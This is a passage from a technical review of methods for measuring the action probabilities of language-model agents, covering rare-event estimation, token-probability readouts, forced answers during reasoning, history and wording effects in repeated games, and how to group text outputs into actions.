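For example, suppose we start eight reasoning traces, each with weight 1/8, and stop them after 200 tokens. A signal computed from the unfinished text, or from the model's internal activations, indicates that one trace is heading towards DOWN and the other seven are not. We then continue four copies of that one trace, each with weight 1/32, and four traces drawn at random from the other seven, each with weight 7/32, so the total weight is still 1. If one of the four copies ends in DOWN and nothing else does, the estimate is 1/32,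 or about 0.03. Counting outcomes in eight ordinary finished traces could only have given 0 or at least 1/8. In practice, we would use many more traces and stop them several times.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any signal, even a useless one. The signal affects only the estimate's variance, which shrinks when texts in the same group have similar chances of ending in the event. With a poor signal, the method may be no better than counting. Their experiments favour the method, but they tested events such as toxic stories, not game moves, so its value for estimating policies is still uncertain. The method also requires a model that can be stopped and resumed mid-text, so it cannot split the output of an agent that answers in one token.

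Importance sampling, the older approach, draws texts from an altered model that makes the event common. It then weights each hit by the ratio of the text's probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. If DOWN has probability 0.001 in the original and 0.2 in the altered version, 100 draws yield about 20 DOWNs with an average weight of 0.005, so the estimate is 20 × 0.005/100 = 0.001. For a long trace, the ratio is a product of thousands of token ratios and can vary so much that a few texts dominate the result. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reviews a method that creates the altered model by adjusting internal activations and needs far fewer samples than counting. It also reviews a method that uses the statistics of extremes to forecast how the worst risks grow from a small set of queries to a full deployment, but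 this applies to many prompts rather than one state.

Changing the parser afterwards affects these methods differently. Liu and colleagues point out that their weighted texts still give an unbiased estimate if the definition of the event changes, but a model altered for the old definition may hardly ever produce the event under the new definition.

Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model and read the replies can't do most of this, but they can still report an upper bound. If the model never chooses DOWN in 385 calls, they can report that its probability is at most about 0.8 per cent. This is a weak bound for a move that ends the game, but reporting it avoids the error of entering 0.00 in a table.

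## Sampled actions compared with token probabilities and forced answers

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can read the probability of its next token directly. One pass through the network gives that probability exactly, apart from rounding, while sampling may need 385 calls to get within 0.05 of it. Reading the probability is the better method when the model writes its move first, because the token probability and the induced policy are then the same. The two can differ widely if the model writes a reasoning trace before the move.

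### The average over reasoning traces

For an agent that reasons first, the induced policy is the average over traces already met on the small grid. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines the parts of that average. A trace's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it, and the answer's probability depends on the complete trace. With x for the prompt and r for a trace,

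π(a | x) = Σ q(r | x) π(a | x, r), with the sum running over all traces r.

Suppose an agent on the small grid settles on RIGHT in 60 per cent of its traces and on UP in the other 40 per cent. After any trace, it makes the move it settled on with probability 0.99 and the other move with probability 0.01. Then

π(RIGHT | x) = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598.

Measuring the move probabilities after a single trace misses most of the uncertainty about the move. The entropy of the move is 0.056 nats once the trace is known, while the entropy of the induced policy is 0.674 nats, twelve times as much, because nearly all the randomness comes from which trace the model writes.

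Averaging the readings over many traces gives the right answer and removes the randomness of the final draw, but the gain is small here. A counted move has variance 0.598 × 0.402 = 0.240, and a reading has variance 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.99 − 0.01)² = 0.230. A margin of 0.05 takes 370 traces with counts and 355 with readings. If the traces left the move more open, with readings of 0.7 and 0.3, the same margin would take 382 traces with counts but only 60 with readings. So this shortcut helps least with agents that make up their minds while reasoning, even though they need it most.

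### Reading the policy when the answer comes first

Direct reading works in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, where agents play a naming game. Two agents meet at random and each picks one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't, and each agent's prompt lists its last few rounds. The required format puts the word first and the reason after it, so the choice sits at a known position with no reasoning before it. (The prompt also tells the model to think step by step, but the format leaves no room to do so before the answer.)

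For each possible memory, the researchers run the model up to that position, take the logits of the two allowed words and apply a softmax at temperature 0.5. Simulated agents then draw their words from the stored probabilities without calling the model again. Each remembered round has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to H rounds has (4^(H+1) − 1)/3 memory states, which is 1,365 for five rounds. Reading the logits takes one pass per state, or 1,365 passes in total, compared with 525,525 calls to sample every state 385 times.

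The researchers also checked the readings against fixed-state sampling. They ran 1,000 trials of Microsoft's Phi-4 model, using the words "his" and "her", in each of the 64 states with a full memory of three rounds. The counts differed from the readings at the 5 per cent significance level in 4 states, and about 3 would be expected by chance. The two methods therefore agree within the limits of the check, which covers one model and one pair of words and has too few trials per state to reveal an error much smaller than 0.03.

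Restricting the softmax to the allowed words divides each word's probability by the total for all allowed words. If the model gives "his" 0.45, "her" 0.30 and everything else 0.25, the restricted probabilities are 0.6 for "his" and 0.4 for "her". As with counts that leave out invalid answers, this suits an agent that repeats the query until it gets a valid answer, as the agents in the naming game did. "Move left" and "move right" probably begin with the same token, so the first token cannot distinguish them. For names with several tokens like these, the researcher has to multiply the probabilities of the tokens in each name.

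Reading token probabilities also helps with long histories that occur only once. In the repeated games of *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), each agent chooses between actions A and B. For each decision made in play, a replay program sends the exact system prompt and conversation back to the same model and requests an action. It limits the answer to one token, requests the log-probabilities (natural logarithms of the probabilities) of 20 candidate first tokens, and rescales the probabilities of A and B to sum to 1. The game record shows only one choice at each history, while the replay gives the probability of each action for an agent that answers immediately.

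Such a reading can miss an action or reflect the wrong temperature. If the list holds the 20 most likely tokens and an action is missing from it, the action's probability is unknown, though it must be below 5 per cent because 20 other tokens are at least as likely. The replay ran at temperature 0.8, so a researcher has to find out whether the server applies the temperature before or after it computes the log-probabilities. With only two possible actions, a probability of 0.73 at temperature 1 becomes 0.78 at 0.8.

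### Changing a label can change the policy

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, use the same read-out to study how conventions spread and collapse in populations of agents. They warn that replacing a single action label can change the policy even when the memory state stays the same, because the model gives systematically different probabilities to different tokens. The payoffs in their game are identical for every label, so they give a player no reason to prefer one.

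These differences can have large consequences once agents interact. One of the sets of labels consists of eight emotion words. In a simulated population based on a DeepSeek model, the convention changed from saying "sadness" to saying "joy" when 3 per cent of the agents always said "joy". The reverse change required more than 63 per cent of the agents to always say "sadness".

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) exploits this effect. Its experiments needed opponents that begin by choosing a given action, such as cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, with a probability of roughly 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. To find them, the researchers tried all 325 pairs of capital letters as names for the two actions and read the model's probabilities for each pair on five prompts, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. This took 1,625 readings per game. Replacing each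 reading with 385 sampled calls would have taken 625,625 calls.

Sampling would not remove this dependence, because the labels are part of the prompt and the counts would reproduce whatever preference they create.

Token probabilities read at the answer also don't carry over to an agent that reasons first. One of the models used by Flint and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, comes from a family trained to reason at length, but their prompt asks for the label first. The probabilities therefore describe an agent that answers before reasoning, and the same model might choose quite differently after a thousand tokens of thought.

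### The answer token after reasoning

The 0.99 in the worked example represents the near-certainty that led Arghal and colleagues to count moves instead of reading the answer token's probability. An experiment with vision-language models, which take images as well as text, shows how strongly earlier text can determine an answer. For *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), researchers had a model reason about and answer 200 problems from MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. The model then reasoned further and answered again, with all the earlier text still in view. The first answer's log-probability was clearly below zero, but from the second round on it rose towards zero, so the model looked almost certain. The researchers argue that ordinary reasoning has the same effect to a lesser degree, even if the trace never states the answer word for word. On OK-VQA, another image-question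 set, traces that mentioned the predicted answer more often tended to give it a higher probability, including when it was wrong.

The first-round result also shows that near-certainty after a trace is common but not universal. Where it is absent, averaging readings over traces can reduce the number of calls needed. A few dozen traces are enough to tell whether this is the case.

### Forced answers

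With open weights, a researcher can also interrupt the trace and make the model answer early. This technique, called forced answering, dates to a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues of whether models rely on their written reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) cuts the trace after each step, adds the marker that closes the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and samples what follows. This produces a series of answers, the first with no reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions and takes a softmax over the logits of the four options, which gives a probability distribution over them at each cut.

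Okcu and colleagues applied the second kind of measurement to moves in their key-and-door grid. They used 95 games played by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The games contained 1,276 decisions, and the median trace was 1,480 tokens long. They cut each trace at up to 80 places, usually 20 tokens apart. At each cut, they added a fixed request for an answer and read the logits of the four moves, which gave 98,310 distributions in total.

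The average probability of the move the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. At the final cut, the forced move matched the actual move in every decision. The probability followed nearly the same path at the 35,379 cuts made before any move had appeared in the trace as a candidate, so the model was not just repeating a move it had already written down.

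Okcu and colleagues define commitment as the earliest cut after which the top-ranked move never changes again. The median commitment came 0.49 of the way through the trace, so about half of the reasoning came after the preference had settled. Commitment came earlier in short traces (a median of 0.32 in the shortest quarter) and later in long ones (0.60 in the longest quarter). In 753 decisions, the text also contained an identifiable conclusion. The forced preference settled before that conclusion in about 99.9 per cent of these decisions, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

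A median commitment point near 0.49 does not prove that the agent decides halfway through the trace and spends the rest justifying its choice. Every trace has a commitment point by definition, since there is always a last change of preference. Even in a long series of fair coin tosses, the last tie between heads and tails falls in the first half with probability one half. Part of the rise from 0.35 to 0.92 also comes from the scoring method, because each decision is scored against the move it ended with.

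How often the preference changed is better evidence. The chance of a different top move at the next cut fell from 13.3 per cent in the first tenth of the trace to 1.9 per cent in the last tenth. The top move still changed six times on average before commitment, and a move with a forced probability above 0.9 had an 8.9 per cent chance of later losing the lead. Preferences therefore become more stable over the trace, but a move with a high forced probability partway through can still lose the lead.

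The same group ran a transplant experiment that bears on the average over traces. They combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of a trace from another, choosing pairs that had ended in different moves. The forced answer gave the transplanted trace's move a mean probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on the length of the transplant, and gave the prompt's original move 0.13 to 0.17. If the written trace can outweigh the board this clearly, a policy estimated from one trace mostly reflects that trace.

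### Whether a forced answer measures the same policy

Cutting a trace at some point and letting the model continue freely gives a second distribution, the probability of each move if the agent is allowed to finish. At the start of the trace, this continuation probability is the induced policy. It rises or falls as the model writes more, but its average over all traces equals the induced policy at every point, because its current value is always the average of its values over everything the model might write next. Forced probabilities need not average to the induced policy, because they describe a different agent whose reasoning stops at the cut.

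The grid data suggest that the two agents differ greatly at the start. If the forced distribution before any reasoning were the induced policy, a move with probability p would be the eventual move in a share p of runs, so the average probability of the eventual move would be Σ p². That sum is 1 for an agent that always makes the same move, 0.5 for an even split between two moves, and 0.25 for an even split among four. Okcu and colleagues found an average of 0.34, which would mean that the agent moves almost at random. But Arghal and colleagues report that the same model made an optimal move 98.7 per cent of the time in a similar key-and-door grid. Few cells have more than two optimal moves, so the sum should be close to 0.5 or above. The gap is wide, though the grids are not identical and the comparison is rough.

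The forced distribution also favored RIGHT. Before any reasoning, RIGHT had a mean probability of 0.66 in decisions that would end in that move, while UP and DOWN had only 0.14 in decisions that would end in those moves. Relying on forced answers would therefore make the agent seem strongly biased toward RIGHT, although much of that bias disappears after reasoning.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) calls forcing a near-exact proxy for the model's committed answer and confidence. On 67 per cent of the test questions, which were about future events, the forecasting model's forced answer matched its most common answer after free reasoning, at between a fiftieth and a seventieth of the cost. One pass with an empty reasoning block reproduced the sampled forced answers almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.982, and also revealed plausible answers that never appeared in 50 full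 runs.

That conclusion is too strong if the goal is to estimate the induced policy. The correlation is between two measurements of the forced distribution, so it doesn't show how closely that distribution matches free reasoning. Forced and free-reasoning answers agreed on 67 per cent of the questions in the main test, and on only 56 per cent of those from early 2026. Free reasoning was only 1.9 percentage points more accurate on the main test, so forcing can nearly match the agent's score while changing its answer on a third of the questions. The answers that never appeared in 50 runs could each still have a probability of up to about 6 per cent, so free reasoning may produce them rarely or not at all.

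A direct way to compare forced answers with sampled behavior is to force an answer at one point in a reasoning trace, then let the model continue from that same point several times. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) does this with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. It compares traces that reached the right answer and then lost it with control traces, matched for difficulty, that ended with the right answer. The forced answer was correct at every point tested in both groups. With eight fresh continuations per point, the model finished with the right answer in 94 of 96 control runs (about 0.98), but in only 48 of 96 runs from the other group (0.50). The forced answers therefore gave no indication of this difference.

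The researchers picked the second group because those traces had gone wrong, so its failure rate of one half is not typical. They also forced a single answer by greedy decoding, and measuring the probability of a forced answer might have revealed some of the difference. Even so, the result rules out treating a forced answer as a forecast of the agent's final answer.

The request for an answer can itself affect the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, the forced answer comes a few tokens after the cut, and the paper notes that the model can use those extra passes to combine information from the earlier text. Okcu and colleagues also found that inserting a neutral sentence just before forcing an answer changed the top move in 9.6 per cent of cases. Anyone who uses forced answers should therefore try several wordings of the request and report how much the results vary.

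### Which method suits which access

The choice depends on what the researcher can see and on whether the agent writes a trace before its move.

| Access | Move comes first | Reasoning trace comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Closed API, text only | Count moves | Count moves |
| Closed API with log-probabilities | Read the first token and check a few states by counting | Count moves |
| Open weights | Read the logits of all allowed moves | Count moves over many traces; use forced answers or continuations to see how a move forms |

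Token probabilities can be available even through a closed API, where the provider runs the model and returns its output. The naming-game research included GPT-4o, which was accessible only through OpenAI's API. But a service that returns log-probabilities may limit how many it lists, and forcing an answer requires writing part of the model's reasoning for it, which a provider may not allow.

If the deployed agent reasons before acting, sampling its actions is better than switching off the reasoning to read the action probabilities directly, because those probabilities describe a different policy. With 100 samples the margin of error is at most 0.10, while skipping the reasoning can make the most probable move improbable, as happened with UP and DOWN in the grid.

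Continuations are a sounder way to study how a decision forms than forced answers, but they take more compute. Sampling eight continuations from each of the 98,310 cuts in the grid would require 786,480 partial traces, many of them hundreds of tokens long. A workable compromise is to force an answer at every cut and sample continuations from a small random selection of cuts. Taking five cuts in each of 20 decisions, with 100 continuations per cut, would require 10,000 runs. That is enough to show whether the agent makes a move nine times in ten when the forced answer gives it a probability of 0.9.

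## What has to be held fixed: board positions, histories and wording

Move probabilities apply only to the prompt used to obtain them, whether a researcher counts moves or reads logits. Two prompts can describe the same position but lead to different moves. On the three-by-three grid, an agent can reach the centre cell by going RIGHT and then UP, or UP and then RIGHT. Both routes end in the same environment state (the cell). If the prompt lists past moves, however, they end in different decision states (the full prompts), each with its own move probabilities.

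The grid is a Markov decision process, so the best moves from the centre are UP and RIGHT whichever way the agent came. A language-model agent may still respond to the route. Suppose it continues the pattern, always going RIGHT after RIGHT, UP and UP after UP, RIGHT. If the two routes are equally common, pooling the moves by cell gives half UP and half RIGHT. That matches the optimal policy that splits evenly between the two moves, although the agent never chooses at random in either decision state.

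### Memory-one strategies in the prisoner's dilemma

Histories matter most in repeated games, where the payoffs and available moves stay the same and only the history changes between rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard payoffs, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores more in any single round, but in the iterated game the same two players play repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier moves.

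The simplest strategies that use the record look back one round. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, define a memory-one strategy by the probability of cooperating in the first round and four further probabilities, one for each outcome of the previous round. The outcome CD means that the player cooperated and the partner defected. Four well-known rules look like this:

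| Rule | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for Tat (copy the partner's last move) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (repeat a move that earned 3 or 5, otherwise change) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Different rules in the table often produce the same moves in a game. Against a partner who always cooperates, every rule except Always Defect produces ten Cs in ten rounds if it opens with C. For this reason, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), which compares ten-round games by language-model agents with the same four rules, assigns each game a set of matching rules instead of a single label. It claims only that a game resembles a rule. Fixed-state sampling can show more about the agent's policy, because the researcher can write prompts in which the last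 round was CD, DC or DD and count the answers to each, even if the agent never met that outcome in play.

### One last round after two histories

Four probabilities, one for each outcome of the last round, describe an agent only if its choice doesn't depend on earlier rounds. Suppose the prompt lists five rounds. The agent cooperates with probability 0.9 after five rounds of mutual cooperation (CC), but with probability 0.3 after four rounds in which the partner defected followed by one round of CC. If the two histories are equally common, the pooled probability of cooperating after CC is 0.6, which is wrong for both histories.

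The pooled figure also depends on the partner. It is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 with a partner who brings about the friendly history four times in five, and 0.42 with one who brings about the hostile history that often. Someone comparing the two figures might conclude that the agent had changed its policy, when only the partner was different.

To test whether an agent plays a memory-one strategy, which depends only on the last round, an experimenter can hold that round fixed, vary the earlier rounds and compare how often the agent plays C. The number of rounds and all the other text should stay the same. If 100 calls per history give 90 Cs after the first history and 30 after the second, the difference is 0.60 with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100) = 0.055. The 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.71 and excludes zero, so the agent does not play a memory-one strategy. Equal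 counts would be weaker evidence that it does, because some other pair of histories might still give different counts. A useful pair contains the same outcomes in a different order, such as (CD, CC, CC, CC, CC) and (CC, CC, CC, CD, CC). Both contain one betrayal, so a difference between them would mean that the agent responds to when the betrayal happened.

Some strategies can be told apart only with invented histories. Grim Trigger cooperates until the partner first defects, then defects for the rest of the game. The memory-one rule that cooperates only after mutual cooperation (CC) makes the same moves in any game it plays from the start, because it also defects after the partner's first defection, and from then on its own last move is always D. The two rules differ only when the last round was CC although the partner had defected earlier, or DC (the agent defected and the partner cooperated)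 although the partner had never defected. Neither rule's own play leads to these positions, so the researcher has to write a history that does. The prompt then attributes to the agent a move it would not have made under either rule, and the answer may partly reflect how the model handles an unlikely record.

### How much history the prompt holds

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, gave an early example of how much the length of the history in the prompt can matter. They had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games, each repeated 100 times. Against a partner who always defected, Llama 2 settled into defection after about 5 to 10 rounds, whether its prompt held the whole game or only the last ten rounds. It kept defecting to the end with the ten-round window, but with the full history it soon began cooperating more again and cooperated almost always after round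 50. The window made no difference to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.

When Llama 2 began to cooperate again, its latest rounds must have looked much like those of the version that kept defecting. Both would fall under "after DD" in a table of four probabilities. Fontana and colleagues suggest that the model was biased towards positive words and had trouble extracting information from long prompts. They used the ten-round window for all their other experiments because they considered defection the only sensible response to a partner who never cooperates. This is a fair way to study agents that can follow the game, but the results then describe agents whose window the researchers chose because it produced sensible play.

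More history had the opposite effect in a much larger experiment. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds, with seven models, four games and windows of 0 to 80 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated as follows:

| Rounds in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
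| Cooperation, per cent | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 12.3 | 20.6 |

Five of the other six models cooperated in practically every round of this game once they could see at least one past round. Over all four games, longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash agents moved around a plane and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Even a minimal memory sharply reduced their cooperation, whereas a single remembered round doubled it for GPT-OSS-20B. The number of past rounds an agent sees is part of the agent, so its effect has to be measured with that agent.

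These rates come from whole games, so they don't show in which decision state the policy changed. Suppose two identical agents each cooperate with probability 0.99 after mutual cooperation and with probability r after anything else. Mutual cooperation then breaks down with probability 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02, and after a breakdown it returns with probability r² in each later round. In the long run, a share r²/(r² + 0.02) of the rounds follow mutual cooperation. The agents cooperate about 95 per cent of the time at r = 0.5 but only about 15 per cent at r = 0.05, although their policy after mutual cooperation is 0.99 in both cases. Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, in which an occasional defection stays in a long record for many rounds and delays the return of trust.

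They also ran an experiment close to the test above in the Trust Game, where cooperating likewise benefits a player only if the partner reciprocates. They kept the prompt at 80 rounds, left the most recent real rounds in place and replaced all earlier ones with invented mutual cooperation. With 2 real rounds and 78 invented ones, cooperation recovered substantially in most of the five models, and the recovery shrank as more real rounds were put back. So the content of the record matters, not just its length. But the agents were playing live, and an agent that cooperated more soon had more cooperation in its recent rounds too. Holding the last two rounds fixed and sampling 100 answers with each version of the older ones would show how much the older rounds contribute by themselves.

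A further experiment paired two copies of Llama 4 Scout, one given a record of 80 rounds and the other a record of 2. In the same games, the copy with the longer record cooperated 28 percentage points less often.

A short history window can also merge different environment states into one decision state. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model play 30 rounds against five simple programs. The prompt contained the last ten rounds but not the opponent's rule. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the prompts for Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger are identical, so the agent must have the same policy against all three. Yet cooperating once would lead Tit for Tat to cooperate again, while the other two would keep defecting. In the games against Tit for Tat, as mutual defections filled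 the window, the model's answers to a question about its opponent increasingly favoured Always Defect, and its probability of defecting rose above one half. Das and Dube note that the prompt sometimes no longer contained the evidence for the right answer, which can make missing information look like a failure to recognise the opponent.

### Counting moves from whole games

A play-record estimate counts an agent's moves in whole games, at whatever states the agent happened to reach. Researchers often use it to study repeated games. *CoopEval* (2026) reports how often each model took each action after each action by its co-player. *SODE* (2026) subtracts an agent's rate of cooperation after CD from its rate after CC, to measure how much less it cooperates when a partner exploits it. Both pool every history that ends the same way, and *CoopEval* also pools across the agent's own last move, so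 CC and DC count as one state. This pooling can make an agent that responds to long-run behaviour seem too forgiving. If most of its CD rounds come from games with a partner who otherwise cooperates, it has good reason to continue cooperating, and the measured drop in cooperation is small.

Some states also come up more often than others in play. For example, an agent might indeed follow a memory-one strategy while its partner cooperates 95 per cent of the time whatever happens. If x is the agent's long-run rate of cooperation, the probabilities in the table below give x = 0.946x + 0.480(1 − x), so x is about 0.90. Multiplying the agent's rates of cooperation and defection by the partner's gives each state's expected share of 1,000 recorded decisions. The last columns show the result if the researcher instead divides 1,000 calls evenly among the four states.

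| Last round | Probability of C | Visits in play | Margin | Fixed-state calls | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.98 | 854 | 0.01 | 250 | 0.02 |
| DC | 0.50 | 96 | 0.10 | 250 | 0.06 |
| CD | 0.30 | 45 | 0.13 | 250 | 0.06 |
| DD | 0.10 | 5 | 0.26 | 250 | 0.04 |

The play record is slightly better in states where the agent's behaviour is obvious, but it is nearly useless after mutual defection, because five visits are too few even to use the margin formula. With a real agent that has a longer memory, rounds of the same game also share much of their history, so 1,000 decisions from ten games may give little more information about some states than ten independent draws.

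In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025), an agent based on the Mixtral model defected either about 20 per cent of the time or about 80 per cent against a partner who always cooperated. Pooling the results into a single rate of about 50 per cent would have hidden this split and misdescribed both kinds of behaviour. The partner's moves were the same throughout, so they can't explain the split. But if the prompt also listed the agent's own moves, a chance defection early on could have changed how the agent played the rest of some games.

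Play records come closest to the policy when the prompt holds little history. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations modelled on an earlier experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma on a network. Each agent saw only the previous round, including its neighbours' choices and payoffs. The researchers counted how often agents cooperated, given their own last move and the share of neighbours who had cooperated. Of nine open-weight models, a version of Llama 4 came closest to the human level of cooperation over time, but its agents followed a different rule. People's cooperation rate changed roughly linearly with the share of cooperating neighbours. On a regular lattice with four neighbours each, the agents' rates typically differed from the human ones by 0.40 after a cooperative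 move and 0.24 after a defection, and their curve after a defection sloped the opposite way from the human one.

Twenty repetitions gave nearly the same curves, so the samples were large enough, but each point on a curve is an average over different prompts. For each of the agent's own two moves, each of the four neighbours may have cooperated or defected and may have earned one of four amounts, so there are 2 × 8⁴ = 8,192 possible prompts behind ten points. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues wanted to compare agents with people, and the average is the right quantity for that. A test of whether agents imitate their richest neighbour would have to hold the choices fixed and vary the payoffs.

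Fixed-state sampling works better than play records for hypothetical questions, such as how an agent would respond to betrayal when no partner in the test games ever betrayed it. But it samples every chosen state equally, including states that the agent would never reach. Play records show which states come up in use and the histories that the agent's own actions produce. When Arghal and colleagues estimated a policy from ten games per grid, they learned nothing about unvisited cells, but they also made no calls for cells that play no part in the agent's performance.

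The two methods work well together. A researcher can record some games, draw 50 decisions from them at random, save each prompt exactly as the model received it, including any earlier reasoning that stays in the agent's context, and sample each one 100 times. The 5,000 calls give an estimate of the policy at each decision state. Because the draw is random, a plain average over the 50 states reflects how often the agent meets such states in use. The replay program described earlier also sent recorded conversations back to the model, but it used token probabilities instead of repeated samples. For rare but important states, such as the round after a first betrayal, the researcher can write the histories and keep them on a separate list.

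### Equivalent wordings

Two prompts with the same position and history are different decision states if their wording differs. Ye and colleagues told agents to be strategic and maximise their payoff, and wrote the instruction as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. In ten-round games between two GPT-5.2 agents, cooperation was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Finding that one model is robust to wording is therefore not evidence that another is.

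Games against a partner who always cooperates indicate how much of the 76-percentage-point gap in cooperation between the paragraph and list agents comes from the decisions themselves. In these games, a round pays 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so agents' average earnings can differ by at most 2 points per round. GPT-5.2 agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than those with the paragraph, so the paragraph agents practically always cooperated and the table agents practically never did. The table agents earned 1.46 points more than the list agents, so the list agents must have cooperated in about 73 per cent of rounds. The gap between paragraph and list is therefore only about 27 percentage points when the partner never defects. The rest of the 76 probably arose as the agents responded to each other's defections.

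Other changes had less effect. Reformatting the history changed cooperation by less than 10 points in most comparisons. Moral language in the rules raised cooperation, but it also gives a reader a reason to cooperate, so it is doubtful that this version is equivalent. The researcher should decide whether versions are equivalent before sampling, by asking whether someone who understood both would have any reason to act differently. By that standard, renaming the actions gives an equivalent version, although it can still change the policy, as the emotion words did.

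Boards also have equivalent versions. Arghal and colleagues rotated, reflected and transposed their grids and swapped start and goal. None of their measures changed significantly over 300 pairs of grids. This is good evidence that the overall results don't depend on the grids' orientation, but weak evidence that the agent has no directional bias. An agent that is good at going RIGHT and poor at going LEFT does well on some grids and badly on their mirror images. If starts and goals are placed at random, the two kinds of grid are equally likely, so the differences cancel on average.

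Comparing the grids cell by cell avoids the cancellation. A quarter turn anticlockwise changes RIGHT to UP, UP to LEFT, LEFT to DOWN and DOWN to RIGHT. If 100 calls from a cell in the original grid gave 62 UP, 28 RIGHT, 10 LEFT and no DOWN, an agent without a favourite direction should give about 62 LEFT, 28 UP, 10 DOWN and no RIGHT from the matching cell in the turned grid. Fifteen RIGHTs from that cell would show that the agent favours RIGHT for some reason other than the route. This is worth checking because the forced answers in the key-and-door grid leaned strongly towards RIGHT.

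The order in which a prompt lists the moves can matter in the same way. Four moves can be listed in 24 orders, but repeatedly moving the first item to the end gives four orders that together put every move in every place once. Suppose an agent goes UP with probability 0.70 when UP is listed first and 0.50 in each of the other three orders. The average over the four orders is 0.55, and listing UP first raises its probability by 0.20 compared with the other three.

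An agent in use normally has one fixed wording, and its policy is the policy under that wording. Averaging over wordings gives the policy of a different agent, one that draws its wording at random before each move. The average is the right figure to report only if the agent does that, or if the claim is about a model across a family of wordings.

In the second case, extra wordings are worth more than extra calls. Let τ be the standard deviation of a move's probability across wordings, and v the average of p(1 − p). With W wordings drawn at random and n calls for each, the variance of the average is

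τ²/W + v/(Wn).

Suppose τ is 0.2 and the average probability is 0.5, which makes v equal to 0.21. Five wordings with 200 calls each give a standard error of 0.09. Fifty wordings with 20 calls each use the same total of 1,000 calls and reduce it to 0.03. The formula assumes that the wordings are a random sample from some larger set, but there is no list of all the ways to describe a game from which to draw one. Five paraphrases by one researcher probably resemble each other more than five by different people, which would make the true uncertainty larger than the formula suggests.

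The separate results should appear next to any average. If one layout gives 90 per cent cooperation and another 14, the average of 52 per cent hides the agent's strong preference under each. Each result also needs enough calls to be reliable on its own. With 20 calls per wording, two wordings that both have a true probability of 0.5 will often differ by 15 points or more by chance.

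## When two pieces of text count as the same action

Answers vary in wording, so anyone who counts them has to decide which ones are the same action. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma may send its partner a message before each round, and ten calls from one decision state return ten differently worded offers to cooperate. One reads "Let's both cooperate", another "I'll play C if you do", and another "We both earn more if neither of us defects". Under word-for-word matching, these are ten actions with a probability of 10 per cent each, and the entropy of the sampled policy is 2.30 nats. If every offer to cooperate counts as the same action, that action has a probability of 100 per cent and the entropy is 0.

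Sampling more calls does not determine which messages count as the same action. As long as every message is new, word-for-word matching gives an entropy of ln n for n calls, which is 2.30 for ten calls and 4.61 for a hundred. That entropy shows only that the agent rarely repeats itself. The rule for grouping messages into actions is part of the parser, and the induced policy is undefined until someone chooses that rule.

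### Formats, rules and grammars

When an agent must act in a required format, the format largely determines which outputs count as the same action. The tool-using agent in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) can call one of 16 named tools or reply, which makes 17 possible actions. The probability of each tool call is the probability that the model starts a tool call, multiplied by the probability that it then names that tool. Both come from the model's next-token probabilities. The entropy over the 17 actions cannot exceed ln 17, or 2.83 nats, and variation in the wording of the reasoning does not inflate it. But this grouping also ignores the arguments of each call, so if one tool issues all refunds, a $10 refund and a $10,000 refund count as the same action.

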